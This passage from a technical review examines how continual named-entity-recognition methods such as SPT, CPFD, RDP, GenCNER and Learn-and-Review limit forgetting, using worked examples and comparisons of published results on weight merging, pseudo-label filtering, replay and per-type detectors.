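This is a weighted average of the old and new values. SPT takes such an average directly. It trains the new model first, without springs, and then merges:

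$$\theta_{merged} = \alpha\,\theta_{old} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{new}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{new types}}{\text{all types so far} + 1}}$$

If each step adds one type, $\alpha$ is 0.42 when the second type arrives and $1 - \sqrt{1/17} \approx 0.76$ when the sixteenth arrives. A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.10 during the sixteenth step ends at about 0.40, so about a quarter of the change remains.

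SPT merges only the weights with the highest Fisher information from the previous step and leaves the others at their new values. A separate formula sets the share of weights merged, which rises from 58% at the second type to 71% at the sixteenth. The Fisher scores may favour recent types, because they come from the previous step, where the text mostly contains the type taught in that step.

In the OntoNotes ablation, macro-F1 was 54.12 without merging, 56.23 when the researchers merged every weight and 58.02 when they merged only the important ones. The figure without merging matches CPFD's published score, so it is probably not from a new run, but the researchers' own rerun of CPFD gave a similar 54.20. The OntoNotes figures are safer to rely on than those for I2B2, where the same paper gives SPT's macro-F1 as 53.07 in the ablation and 62.32 in the main comparison. Merging adds little time.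 On a nine-step I2B2 schedule, SPT took 1,236 minutes and CPFD took 1,195.

Keeping three quarters of the old value should make new types harder to learn. We can check this against the researchers' average scores for old and new types on OntoNotes, with one type per step.

| Method | Old types | New types |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.49 | 53.49 |
| PODNet | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| LUCIR | 26.22 | 37.73 |
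| ExtendNER | 29.63 | 41.11 |
| CFNER | 37.74 | 55.01 |
| CPFD | 53.31 | 62.33 |
| SPT | 57.85 | 64.30 |

SPT scored 4.5 points higher than CPFD on old types and 2 points higher on new ones. Across all ten schedules on the three datasets, its lead on new types ranged from 0.35 to 6.54 points, so merging shows no loss of plasticity here. ExtendNER does lose plasticity, scoring 12 points below plain fine-tuning on new types.

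However, these scores measure more than the ability to learn. A labeller that marks old entities as the newest type loses precision on that type, which is probably one reason plain fine-tuning scores lower than CPFD and SPT on new types as well. Merging may raise the new-type score by reducing such mistakes, even if the model has learned slightly less about the type. The comparison does not include a labeller trained only on each new type, which would give a clearer reference point.

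Eighteen steps may also be too few for a loss of plasticity to appear. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained on very long sequences of tasks gradually become worse at learning new ones, even when they aren't constrained to stay close to an earlier model. SPT's formula adds a further restriction, because $\alpha$ keeps rising with the number of types. At the hundredth type, $\alpha$ would be 0.90, and the most important 73% of the weights would keep only a tenth of each change.

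## Pseudo-labelling: letting the old model fill in the missing labels

Constraints on features and weights limit the damage from mislabelled entities, but the training data still mark "Curie" as O. Pseudo-labelling changes the data by having the old model label the new text. Its predictions replace the O labels, and the new model trains on the result as if annotators had produced it. This is a form of self-training, which is also used outside continual learning. In self-training, a model trained on a small annotated set labels more text, and its confident predictions are added to the training set for the next round.

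### Combining old and new labels

At step 2 the old model, frozen after step 1, runs over every sentence in the new data. Tokens that the annotators gave a new label keep it, while tokens they marked O take the old model's most probable label, which may again be O. The labels for "Marie Curie worked in Paris" therefore change from O, O, O, O, LOC to PER, PER, O, O, LOC.

The new model then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. For "Curie", it initially predicts 0.08 for O, 0.72 for PER and 0.20 for LOC. The table compares three possible targets for the word. The soft target is the old model's probabilities, as in distillation. The gradients are calculated without rescaling the new model's probabilities for the old labels.

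| Target for "Curie" | Gradient for O | Gradient for PER | Gradient for LOC | PER after one full-size update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, as annotated | −0.92 | +0.72 | +0.20 | 0.49 |
| PER, the pseudo-label | +0.08 | −0.28 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
| O 0.10 and PER 0.90, the soft target | −0.02 | −0.18 | +0.20 | 0.78 |

The pseudo-label gives exactly the gradients that complete annotation would have given.

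The old model can supply labels only for types it already knows. A poster by Zhang and colleagues illustrates this with the sentence "Bin was in Japan yesterday", from a step that teaches countries. The old model labels "Bin" as a person, and the annotators label "Japan" as a country. "Yesterday" is a date, a type the model will learn only later, so its target stays O. Pseudo-labels correct the shift in the O label caused by earlier types, but the model still has to unlearn O for later ones.

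Distillation alone may not be enough if the cross-entropy loss still uses the annotators' O. In RDP, a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines pseudo-labels with their relation and self-entropy losses, the distillation losses on a token marked O have a total weight of 1.3, against 1 for cross-entropy. Suppose "Curie" is still annotated O and the old model gives PER a probability of 0.90. Leaving self-entropy aside, the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives PER 0.51 and O 0.49. If the old model had given PER 0.80, O would have the higher probability. With the pseudo-label, cross-entropy also uses PER as its target, and the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives PER 0.94.

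### Hard labels against soft targets

A pseudo-label is a hard label, so it puts all the probability on one tag and discards the old model's uncertainty. Suppose the old model gives a real person's name 0.45 for PER and 0.55 for O. The pseudo-label is then O, the same misleading target as before, whereas a soft target would keep the 0.45 for PER. When the old model is right, discarding the uncertainty helps, because training moves "Curie" towards 1 for PER instead of stopping at 0.90.

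Monaikul and colleagues compared ExtendNER with a version that trains on hard labels. Averaged over all steps and type orders, soft targets scored 0.37 F1 points higher on CoNLL-2003 and 0.81 higher on OntoNotes, with p below 0.0001 in both cases. The p-values are so low partly because the test compares F1 sentence by sentence, and thousands of data points are enough to detect a very small difference. The CoNLL-2003 test set contains 5,613 entities, so 0.37 points is very roughly twenty more correct entities.

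If we add these gaps to the one between ExtendNER and a model trained on full annotation, hard labels score about 0.6 points below full annotation on CoNLL-2003 and 1.6 points below on OntoNotes. In these favourable tests, both kinds of target worked nearly as well as full annotation.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two under more difficult conditions, with a greedy split and one new type per step. They tested simple versions first and then tried hard labels in CFNER, which normally uses soft ones. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over all steps.

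| Dataset | Self-training (hard) | ExtendNER (soft) | CFNER with hard labels | CFNER with soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2B2 | 14.76 | 24.05 | 33.43 | 36.26 |
| OntoNotes | 33.24 | 32.84 | 41.28 | 42.22 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 72.88 | 73.04 | 79.11 | 79.11 |

Within CFNER, soft targets scored higher on two datasets and tied on the third. But the lead on OntoNotes is 0.94 points, which is less than CFNER's standard deviation of 1.10 across five runs. On I2B2 the lead is 2.83 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of 2.24.

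The one large gap, between the simple versions on I2B2, shrank when Zhang and colleagues reran both for their paper on SPT. Self-training scored 20.11, with a standard deviation of 7.76, and ExtendNER scored 23.11. ExtendNER scored higher on eight of the ten schedules in that rerun, compared with six of the ten in Zheng's results.

Replacing soft targets with cross-entropy in *GenCNER*, the method that writes entities out as text, lowered its final macro-F1 on OntoNotes from 89.95 to 89.58 on a random split, and from 88.76 to 88.29 when each step used only sentences containing the new type. Soft targets probably have an advantage, since most comparisons favour them, but it is usually smaller than the variation between training runs. A builder who finds hard labels simpler therefore loses little performance by using them.

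### Filtering by entropy

A greater risk is that the old model's predictions are wrong. The first filter, from CPFD by Zhang and colleagues, discards the old model's least certain predictions. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the old model's probabilities, using the same formula as RDP's self-entropy loss. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With two labels, it is 0.06 for a token with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, 0.33 for "Curie" at 0.90 and 0.10, and 0.69 for an even split.

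Before each step, the old model runs over the whole new training set. CPFD groups the tokens marked O by the label the old model predicts for them, including O, and finds the median entropy of the predictions in each group. It keeps a pseudo-label only if the prediction's entropy is below its group's median. A separate threshold for each label protects rare types, whose predictions are often less certain and might all fail a common threshold.

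Because the threshold is a median, CPFD rejects about half of every group however good the old model is. Suppose the old model labels five tokens PER, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The filter keeps only the first two, so it rejects "Curie" at 0.90 even though the prediction is correct. If the old model were wrong about most of the tokens in a group, the filter would still accept about half of the group.

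CPFD gives the rejected tokens no hard label, rather than returning them to O, so they add nothing to the cross-entropy loss. They still influence training because CPFD also distils attention weights and output probabilities from the old model. If the output distillation covers every token, "Curie" still has a soft target.

The CPFD paper gives an example from a step that teaches the new model to label sums of money, using a sentence about Australia giving China a grant of 20 million Australian dollars. The old model correctly labels "Australia" and "China", but it also labels "provide" as part of a country's name, "with" as the start of a date and "cooperation" as part of a language's name. The entropy filter rejects the labels on "provide" and "cooperation". The label on "with" survives because the filter cannot catch mistakes the old model makes confidently.

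The rejected half of the O group, the tokens with the highest entropy, probably includes entities that the old model narrowly missed. Training on those entities as O would teach the new model to miss them too.

The filter also changes the balance between labels, because it keeps every token annotated with a new label. If a step has 900 tokens that the old model labels O, 50 that it labels as old entities and 50 with new labels, filtering leaves about 450, 25 and 50. The share of new entities rises from 5% to 9.5%, while the number of old-entity tokens falls to half the number of new ones.

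### Correcting labels with prototypes

RDP corrects doubtful labels instead of discarding them. It uses prototypes, which are average feature vectors. The old model first labels the new text in the ordinary way. For each label $e$, RDP then averages the old encoder's features over all the tokens with that label, which gives the prototype $\eta_e$. Each token $i$ with features $h_i$ gets a weight for each label that depends on its distance to the prototype:

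$$\omega_{i,e} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - \eta_e \rVert)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\lVert h_i - \eta_{e'} \rVert)}$$

RDP multiplies the old model's probabilities by these weights and takes the label with the highest product.

Suppose the old model gives "Curie" in "the Curie temperature" a probability of 0.80 for PER and 0.20 for O. The token's features are at a distance of 10 from the PER prototype and 8 from the O prototype, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives 0.10 for PER and 0.18 for O, which changes the pseudo-label from PER to O, the correct label.

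The prototype can help because it is computed directly from the features, which makes it a partly independent check on the output layer. It also averages over many tokens, so a few wrong labels have little effect. But if most of the tokens in a group are mislabelled, the prototype will be close to them and will reinforce the mistakes. This is most likely for rare types, which have few tokens to average.

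The weights may also be stronger than intended. Each extra unit of distance divides a label's weight by 2.7, and distances between vectors of 768 numbers could easily differ by several units. The nearest prototype would then determine the label almost regardless of the old model's probabilities.

### Filtering by type-specific confidence

GenCNER applies its filter to whole entities. The old model outputs a start token, an end token and a type for each entity, and the entity's confidence is the lowest of their three probabilities.

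GenCNER sets the threshold for each type to the smaller of a value tuned for that type and the median confidence of the old model's predictions for it. The tuned values on OntoNotes range from 0.63 for cardinal numbers to 0.84 for persons. If the median for persons is 0.92, the threshold is 0.84 and GenCNER keeps more than half of the predictions. If the median is 0.75, the threshold is 0.75 and GenCNER keeps half. GenCNER therefore keeps at least half of the predictions for each type and can keep nearly all of them when the old model is reliable, which CPFD cannot do because its threshold is the median.

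The researchers tuned the thresholds on validation data. Choosing a good threshold for an old type requires annotated examples of that type, which someone updating an old model may no longer have in practice.

Rejection is also harsher here than in CPFD. The new model learns to write out a list of entities. A rejected entity is missing from that list, so training teaches the model to leave it out, much as an O label would. This may help explain why F1 rose and then fell as the researchers raised the threshold. Their own explanation is that a high threshold leaves too few training examples.

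### How much the filters add

The table lists the macro-F1 scores from the three papers by Zhang's group, with one new type added per step. Each row is a separate system, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

| System | Dataset | No pseudo-labels | Unfiltered pseudo-labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDP (prototypes) | OntoNotes | 39.54 | 46.09 | 53.56 |
| RDP (prototypes) | I2B2 | 31.66 | 39.86 | 44.00 |
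| CPFD (entropy) | OntoNotes | 46.68 | not reported | 54.12 |
| CPFD (entropy) | I2B2 | 37.39 | not reported | 48.34 |
| SPT (entropy) | OntoNotes | not reported | 55.40 | 58.02 |
| SPT (entropy) | I2B2 | not reported | 50.95 | 53.07 |

Adding pseudo-labels of some kind improves systems that already use distillation by 7 to 14 points. On OntoNotes, prototypes add 7.5 points to RDP and the entropy threshold adds 2.6 to SPT.

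This does not show that prototypes are the better filter. SPT also merges old and new weights and distils attention, so its old model probably makes fewer mistakes for a filter to remove. In a direct comparison of the full methods, CPFD scored higher than RDP on six of the ten standard schedules and lower on four, with a gap of under three points on eight. A fair test would put both filters into the same system, but none of the three papers does this.

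GenCNER's filter adds less, perhaps because the model is already close to its upper bound. Removing the filter lowered GenCNER's final macro-F1 on OntoNotes from 89.95 to 89.43 on the random split, and from 88.76 to 87.41 when every training sentence contained the new type. The researchers suggest that those sentences contain more old entities alongside new ones, so the old model makes more predictions and more mistakes.

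### Re-weighting after pseudo-labelling

After pseudo-labelling, the training data usually contain more tokens of the new types than of the old ones, which tilts the model towards the new types. CPFD tries to correct this by giving the two groups different weights in the cross-entropy loss. With $N_{old}$ and $N_{new}$ for the number of tokens of old and new types, the weight on an old-type token is

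$$\eta = 0.5 + \sigma\!\left(\frac{N_{old}}{N_{new}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ratio is never negative, so the sigmoid is at least 0.5 and the weight lies between 1 and 1.5. Every other token has a weight of 1.

The formula raises the weight of old types, but raises it most when extra weight is least needed. The table compares it with a version that swaps the two counts in the ratio.

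| Old-type tokens | New-type tokens | Weight as printed | Weight with the ratio inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.08 |

The printed formula increases the weight of the old type by only 2% when there are ten new-type tokens for every old one, but by 45% when there are three old-type tokens for every new one. The researchers want to offset a shortage of old-type tokens, which would require inverting the ratio. The SPT paper printed the same formula two years later. The printed formula may be a mistake that isn't in the code, or the code may also work this way.

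The published results fit either explanation. Removing the re-weighting lowered CPFD's macro-F1 from 54.12 to 52.94 on OntoNotes and from 48.34 to 45.35 on I2B2. Both versions of the formula give old types extra weight, and a small general boost could produce differences of this size. Even the inverted version would only partly correct a severe imbalance, because a weight of 1.5 offsets little of a ten-to-one ratio.

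### How errors build up over many steps

As with distillation, each model passes its mistakes on to the next, here through the training labels. If each old model finds 95% of the old entities in the new text, and the new model learns to find only those, the last model in an 18-step OntoNotes run would find 42% ($0.95^{17}$) of the first-type entities that the first model found. For a type learned at step 10, the figure would be 66%, and the average over all 18 types would be 67%. False entities can build up in the same way.

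This calculation assumes that the new model copies every omission, and there are several reasons why it might not.

The old model's scattered mistakes tend to cancel out. If it misses one person in twenty and nothing in the features sets the missed ones apart, the loss is lowest when the new model gives PER a probability of 0.95 for all twenty. The new model then labels all of them PER, including the one the old model missed. Systematic mistakes remain, because the new model can learn them as easily as any other pattern. For example, if the old model always misses surnames that are also ordinary words, such as "Brown", the new model can learn to miss them too. It also starts from the old model's weights, so it makes the same mistakes from the outset.

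The model's weights also retain knowledge from earlier steps, independently of the labels. A name that the old model misses in the new text becomes a bad training example, but it does not erase what the model learned from the original annotations. Each step brings new sentences, and the annotators' labels override some of the old model's mistakes. If the old model labels "Washington" as a person in a sentence about the city, a LOC annotation corrects it.

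In experiments by Monaikul and colleagues, the first OntoNotes type learned still scored about 78 after five updates. If it had lost 5% of its score at each update, it would have ended at about 60. The models used soft targets under favourable conditions, so the result is close to a best case.

The RDP paper allows a harder test because it reports old and new types separately for each step on CoNLL-2003. The table compares macro-F1 on the types the model had already learned, before and after each update. The model learned the types in the order location, miscellaneous, organisation, person.

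| Update | Types already known | ExtendNER | CFNER | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | LOC | 85.96 → 82.90 | 85.96 → 85.62 | 85.96 → 86.53 |
| Second | LOC, MISC | 70.90 → 66.36 | 77.44 → 73.39 | 79.77 → 76.79 |
| Third | LOC, MISC, ORG | 67.08 → 62.00 | 73.71 → 71.46 | 77.86 → 76.29 |

On average, ExtendNER kept 94% of its score on the known types at each update, while CFNER kept 97% and RDP 98%. The 95% in the calculation is therefore a realistic rate for the weaker methods. If these rates held for 17 updates, the first type would keep about 36% of its score under ExtendNER and 75% under RDP. That is a long way to extrapolate from three updates, and the OntoNotes types differ a lot in difficulty.

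Inherited mistakes don't cause all of the loss. A model that labels old entities as the newest type also loses F1 on the old types, even if its teacher labelled those entities perfectly. RDP's small gain on locations at the first update is within the variation between runs, so it is safest to assume that the new model matched the old one.

GenCNER's test of its filter gives a more direct sign that label errors compound. When every training sentence contained the new type, the filtered version's macro-F1 was 0.72 points higher than the unfiltered version's after the first update and 1.35 points higher after the fifth. On the random split, the gap grew from 0.28 to 0.52 points. Both gaps roughly doubled, as one would expect if unfiltered mistakes pass from each model to the next.

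## Replay: bringing back old examples, synthetic ones or class averages

Distillation and pseudo-labelling both rely on the old model finding old entities in the new text. If a labeller learned sports teams at step 1 and step 2 teaches restaurants from reviews, the old model finds almost no teams to label, so the training data contain almost nothing that would preserve the team label. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Learn and Review* that they were the first to point out this requirement. Replay removes it by bringing old material back into training as stored sentences, generated sentences or averages of old features.

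### When the new text contains few old entities

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning for Named Entity Recognition* that a large new training set acts as an unlabelled replay set for the old types. They study steps with only a few annotated examples per type, whose text may contain no old entities. *Prompt Tuning for Few-Shot Continual Learning Named Entity Recognition* calls this problem the few-shot distillation dilemma. In its CoNLL-2003 tests with five or ten examples per type, ordinary distillation methods such as ExtendNER did poorly. The paper's own method appends short templates to every training sentence, such as "England belongs to A-LOC", where A-LOC is the anchor word for locations. It stores a few entity words per type and no old sentences.

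The effect of old entities appearing in new training text is harder to isolate with larger training sets. In *A Neural Span-Based Continual Named Entity Recognition Model*, Zhang and Chen (2023) trained labellers on six OntoNotes types one at a time, using either a random split or only the sentences that contained each step's new type. On test sentences with at least one learned type, ExtendNER's final macro-F1 was 3.88 points below joint training with the random split and 8.73 below with the filtered text. AddNER, which has a separate O label for each step, was 4.02 and 4.66 points below. Both methods distilled on the same sentences, so a shortage of old entities cannot fully explain ExtendNER's loss, and its single O label probably contributes.

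Xia and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement, by varying the number of generated sentences for the old types on CoNLL-2003. After the fourth step, macro-F1 was 77.91 for ExtendNER, which uses no such sentences, and 82.96 with 100 sentences per earlier step, 84.33 with 500, 84.93 with 1,000 and 85.74 with 3,000. Almost two thirds of the gain came with the first 100 sentences, a small number next to the 2,698 to 5,127 real training sentences in each step. Some of that first gain may come from extra training, because every version with generated sentences also had a second training round, which the researchers did not run without those sentences.

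### Keeping a few real examples

The simplest form of replay keeps some old sentences and mixes them into later training. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues published the best-known version, iCaRL, for image classification in 2017. It chooses examples whose average features lie close to the average of the whole class. At test time it compares each input with the averages of the stored examples and picks the nearest class, so it doesn't rely on an output layer that favours the newest classes.

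Ma and colleagues adapted this to named entity recognition with five examples per type. They took the five most frequent words of each type and one random sentence containing each word. This is easy to do, but it favours common names over the unusual ones that a labeller is more likely to forget.

Labels apply to single tokens, but replay has to store whole sentences because the context helps to determine the label, according to the survey *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (2024). Other words in a stored sentence may lack labels for types added later. Suppose a labeller stores "Marie Curie worked in Paris" at step 1 as an example of PER, with "Paris" marked O. If step 2 adds LOC, replaying the sentence trains the model not to label "Paris" as a location, while the new data train it to do the opposite.

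Distillation does not solve this by itself. In the new text, a word the annotators marked O is not a location, so the old model's 0.95 for O on a word like "worked" is a safe target. In a stored sentence, a word marked O may still be a location, and the old model gives "Paris" 0.95 for O as well. Wang and colleagues handle the same problem in synthetic data by adding the new model's probabilities for the new types to its probability for O before comparing it with the old model, as Cermelli's group did with the background in images.

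Ma and colleagues gave several methods the same five examples per type. The table shows micro-F1 after the last step. Few-NERD was split into 11 steps of six types each, and OntoNotes into six steps of three types each.

| Method | Stored examples | Few-NERD | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Monaikul and colleagues) | None | 25.17 | 60.49 |
| The same, with examples and nearest-average classification | 5 per type | 28.05 | 61.48 |
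| iCaRL | 5 per type | 42.27 | 77.14 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 5 per type | 51.16 | 83.18 |
| Training on text with old and new types annotated | Not needed | 66.33 | 87.40 |

How a method uses its examples appears to matter more than having them. Adding examples to the distillation method gained only 1 to 3 points, while iCaRL scored about 14 to 16 points more with the same examples.

Ma's group use their stored examples to find old entities in the new text. They average the old encoder's features over each type's five examples, then relabel any O token close enough to one of these averages with that type. The threshold depends on how far the stored examples lie from their averages. In one run on Few-NERD, this relabelling found 99% of the old entity tokens at step 1, but only 57% of its labels were correct. By step 7 it found 71%, and 75% of its labels were correct. The group also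 train the encoder to pull together O tokens that are as similar to one another as examples of a known type are, so that future types form clusters before anyone annotates them.

### Learn-and-Review

Learn-and-Review, the method of Xia and colleagues, generates sentences that resemble the old ones instead of storing the originals. After each step, it trains a small language model, a one-layer recurrent network, to predict the next word in that step's text. It keeps these models for later steps and samples new sentences from them one word at a time.

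A new step then has two stages. The learning stage is essentially ExtendNER and produces a provisional model. In the reviewing stage, each old generator produces 3,000 unlabelled sentences. The old model supplies probabilities for the old types, and the provisional model supplies them for the new type. The final model starts from the provisional one and trains on the generated and new sentences together. This avoids the problem of the stored "Paris", because the provisional model can recognise a location in a generated sentence.

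The formula for joining the two sets of probabilities may train the new model to prefer the wrong label. Suppose the old model gives a generated "Paris" 0.95 for O and 0.05 for PER, and the provisional model gives it 0.90 for LOC. If the target simply concatenates these probabilities, they add up to 1.90, and the loss is lowest when the new model gives O 0.50, LOC 0.47 and PER 0.03. Training would then slightly favour O over LOC. Whether this happens depends on how the code treats O, which the paper doesn't specify.

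In Learn-and-Review's own tests, each step used only the sentences containing its new type. On CoNLL-2003, Learn-and-Review finished at 85.74, against 77.91 for ExtendNER and 88.90 for joint training. On OntoNotes the scores were 83.02, 79.56 and 89.30. The reviewing stage of the last step accounts for 4.1 of the 7.8 points gained over ExtendNER on CoNLL-2003 and 1.0 of the 3.5 on OntoNotes. The rest of the gain was present before that stage, because earlier reviews had given the last step a better teacher.

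Learn-and-Review's gain almost disappears when the new text already contains many old entities. In the random-split comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, it ended slightly below ExtendNER on OntoNotes (84.42 against 84.96) and slightly above it on Few-NERD (57.02 against 56.16). On OntoNotes it trailed by 1 to 3 points at every step from the second to the fifth. These gaps are uncertain because the ExtendNER scores are identical to those Zhang and Chen published in 2023, using a larger version of BERT than the 2026 paper describes. Still, Learn-and-Review led by 3.5 points on filtered text but had no clear lead on a random split, as one would expect if its main contribution is to supply missing old entities.

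Generated sentences may not be the best remedy, even on filtered text. In that setting, Zhang and Chen's AddNER scored 85.82 on OntoNotes, while Xia's group reported 83.02 for Learn-and-Review. AddNER had the larger encoder, but it also came closer to its own joint-training score, falling 4.7 points short compared with 6.3 for Learn-and-Review.

Wang and colleagues synthesize old examples without a generator. They choose a random sequence of old labels, start from random token features, and adjust the features by gradient descent until the old model assigns those labels. This alone can produce inputs unlike any real sentence, so they also use a second network to distinguish the synthetic tokens' internal features from those of the new text, and adjust the synthetic tokens to make the two harder to tell apart. They leave the synthetic old entities out of this comparison because the new text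 contains no old entities, and making them resemble it would make them less like their own types.

### Replaying average features

A class average, or prototype, is smaller than a sentence or a generator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Replay with Old-class Focusing Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Named Entity Recognition*, store a short statistical summary of each type after the step that teaches it:

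- the number of tokens of that type in the step's training data, $N_e$;
- the average direction of their feature vectors and its standard deviation, each a list of 768 numbers;
- the average length of the vectors and its standard deviation.

In later steps, the method draws a random direction and a random length from these statistics and multiplies them to get an artificial feature vector. It passes this vector, with its old label, directly to the output layer. It replays each type $N_e$ times per epoch, spread evenly over the batches.

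When a step annotates only locations, no token pulls the PER weights back towards the features of persons, so the replayed PER vectors do this instead. These vectors vary randomly because a single average would teach the output layer only one point for each type. Qiu's group had replayed averages without this variation, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of their advantage to the added variety.

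Replay keeps the imbalance of the original data. A type with 7,500 training tokens is replayed 7,500 times per pass and one with 66 is replayed 66 times, so the model gets little practice on rare types. The printed formulas for length are also probably wrong, because they scale every vector to length 1 before computing the statistics, which would make every average length 1 and every deviation 0.

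### Why prototypes go stale

A prototype records where the encoder placed a type's features when the labeller learned that type. Suppose each feature vector had only two numbers and the encoder placed person names around (2, 1) after step 1. If training on locations then moves person names to around (1, 2), replaying the old prototype will keep training the output layer to recognise persons at (2, 1), where the features of real names no longer lie.

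In the French labeller for transcribed speech, Zhang and colleagues found that the update on phone numbers and email addresses shifted the average features by a distance of 2.96 for persons, 2.82 for locations and 1.28 for organisations. Training on all the types together moved them similar distances overall (3.52, 2.16 and 2.20), and F1 on the old types hardly changed, because the output layer could adjust along with the encoder. A stored prototype cannot adjust, but stored sentences can be processed again by the current encoder. The prototypes that Zhang and colleagues use in RDP to correct pseudo-labels also avoid the problem, because they are computed from the new text at each step.

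Liu and colleagues limit the drift with a second loss, which penalises the squared difference between a token's features in the old and new encoders. It applies only to tokens that the old model labels as an old type. This keeps the features of "Curie" close to their old values but lets those of "Paris" and "worked" change, so the encoder can still learn locations.

Because of this restriction, the loss is zero everywhere if the new text contains no old entities, and the encoder can drift while replay keeps using outdated prototypes. The method's protection is therefore weakest in the situation that replay is supposed to handle, and the published tests do not include such a case.

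### Results and ablation

On Few-NERD, with six types per step, every method had a macro-F1 of 48.73 after the first step. After the eleventh, prototype replay was still at 48.41, against 39.76 for CFNER, 38.68 for RDP and 31.61 for ExtendNER. Its lead was smaller on I2B2 and OntoNotes, where it finished 0.34 to 7.20 points ahead of the best earlier method in the comparison across four schedules per dataset. The tables do not include the variation between runs, and the smallest of these leads would fall well within the spread that Zheng's group reported for CFNER. The comparison also leaves out CPFD, a strong method from 2023.

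The researchers also tested the method with each part removed in turn, on schedules that start with 12 types and add one at a time. The columns for old and new types show averages over the steps.

| Dataset | Version | After the last step | Old types | New types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2B2 | Without replay | 55.01 | 66.06 | 57.27 |
| I2B2 | Without feature distillation | 66.75 | 70.10 | 73.32 |
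| I2B2 | Full method | 72.78 | 74.67 | 76.57 |
| OntoNotes | Without replay | 64.45 | 73.47 | 53.64 |
| OntoNotes | Without feature distillation | 67.77 | 73.72 | 53.85 |
| OntoNotes | Full method | 70.66 | 74.70 | 61.59 |

Replay adds two to three times as much to the final score as feature distillation does. Surprisingly, it helps new types more than old ones, by 19 points against 9 on I2B2 and by 8 against 1 on OntoNotes. The likely reason is again that without replay the model gives the new type's label to more old entities, which lowers the new type's precision. The old types lose less because their score is an average over at least twelve types, so a mistake on one of them has little effect.

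### Storage, privacy and the missing comparison

Storage space is a weak reason not to keep example sentences. Five sentences for each of Few-NERD's 66 types, at about 25 words each, take up roughly 50 kilobytes. Liu and colleagues keep statistics of 1,539 numbers per type, or about 400 kilobytes for the same 66 types. Xia's group report that their CoNLL-2003 generator takes up 50 megabytes. All of these are small next to BERT, which takes up more than 400 megabytes.

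Privacy is a more serious problem with storing old examples. I2B2 consists of medical records, and its label types are the details that identify patients and staff, such as names, dates and phone numbers. Storing the most frequent words of each type, each with a sentence around it, would preserve the details the labeller is meant to remove. A hospital could replace the names with invented ones, but the examples would be somewhat less realistic.

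Generated sentences may still reveal private training data. Xia and colleagues expect random sampling to produce varied sentences instead of copies, but they did not check this. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a language model of the same general kind, trained on company emails. Class averages reveal less, although the average of a type with only two or three tokens stays close to the individual tokens.

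Where the rules allow a few stored sentences, replaying them may well beat the elaborate methods that store none. iCaRL's lead over memory-free distillation in Ma's tests suggests this. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also suggests it, because its language models kept much of their earlier knowledge of people's biographies when replayed text made up only 10% of the training data. But Ma's group did not test CFNER, RDP or prototype replay, and Liu's group did not test any method with stored sentences.

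The published scores are not directly comparable. After 11 steps of six types on Few-NERD, Ma's method reached a macro-F1 of 46.8, averaged over three type orders, and prototype replay reached 48.41. But ExtendNER, the distillation method from Monaikul's group, scored 16.5 in Ma's tests and 31.61 in Liu's. The two tests divide the sentences differently, and Liu's group added a further distillation loss to ExtendNER. A useful experiment would give prototype replay and CFNER the same five sentences per type and run them on the same splits, including one in which the new text contains almost no old entities.

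## A separate yes-or-no detector for each label type

In a softmax, all the labels share a total probability of 1. Training a model to label "Curie" as O in text annotated for locations therefore also lowers its probability for PER. Distillation, pseudo-labels and replay repair or outweigh this damage. Another approach avoids the shared total by giving each label type its own yes-or-no detector. The location detector can then learn that "Curie" is not a location, while the person detector learns nothing from that annotation.

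Such a detector turns its score $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When a detector is trained with cross-entropy on its yes-or-no answer, the gradient for its score is $p - Y$, where $Y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so it doesn't depend on any other type's score. If the new location detector gives "Curie" a probability of 0.20, the gradient is +0.20 for LOC and zero for PER, compared with +0.72 for PER in the softmax. Adding the detector leaves PER at the old model's 0.90, whereas adding a LOC output to the softmax lowered it to 0.72 before any training.

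Types added later also cause less trouble. At step 1 the person detector learned that "Paris" is not a person. That is still true at step 2, so the model has no O label to unlearn.

*SSUL* (2021), an image-segmentation paper, applies the same argument to a background output with its own sigmoid. Suppose the old "sofa" output is frozen and gives a sofa pixel a score of 4, but the new annotation marks the pixel as background. With a softmax, the gradient on the background score is −0.88 when that score is 2, and shrinks to −0.12 only when the score reaches 6, by which point the pixel is classified as background. With a sigmoid, the gradient is −0.12 at a score of 2, whatever the sofa score is. The background score still rises slowly, but it would need much more training to pass 4.

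SSUL scored 67.61 without stored pictures, compared with PLOP's 54.64, on the test in which a model learns 15 kinds of object and then five more one at a time. SSUL also froze its feature extractor after the first step, used pseudo-labels and added an output for unknown objects, so only part of the gain can be due to the sigmoids.

### AddNER: a separate O for each step

AddNER, which Monaikul and colleagues tested alongside ExtendNER, moves toward a separate detector for each type by giving each learning step its own output layer and its own O label. At step 2, every token trains both layers, the new one with cross-entropy on the annotation and the old one with distillation, whereas ExtendNER applies only one of the two losses to each token.

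The drawback is that the rules for merging the layers can lose an entity. They treat an I- tag as O unless it continues the entity on the preceding token. If the step-1 layer labels "Curie" I-PER but no layer has marked "Marie" as the start of a person, the model misses the whole name.

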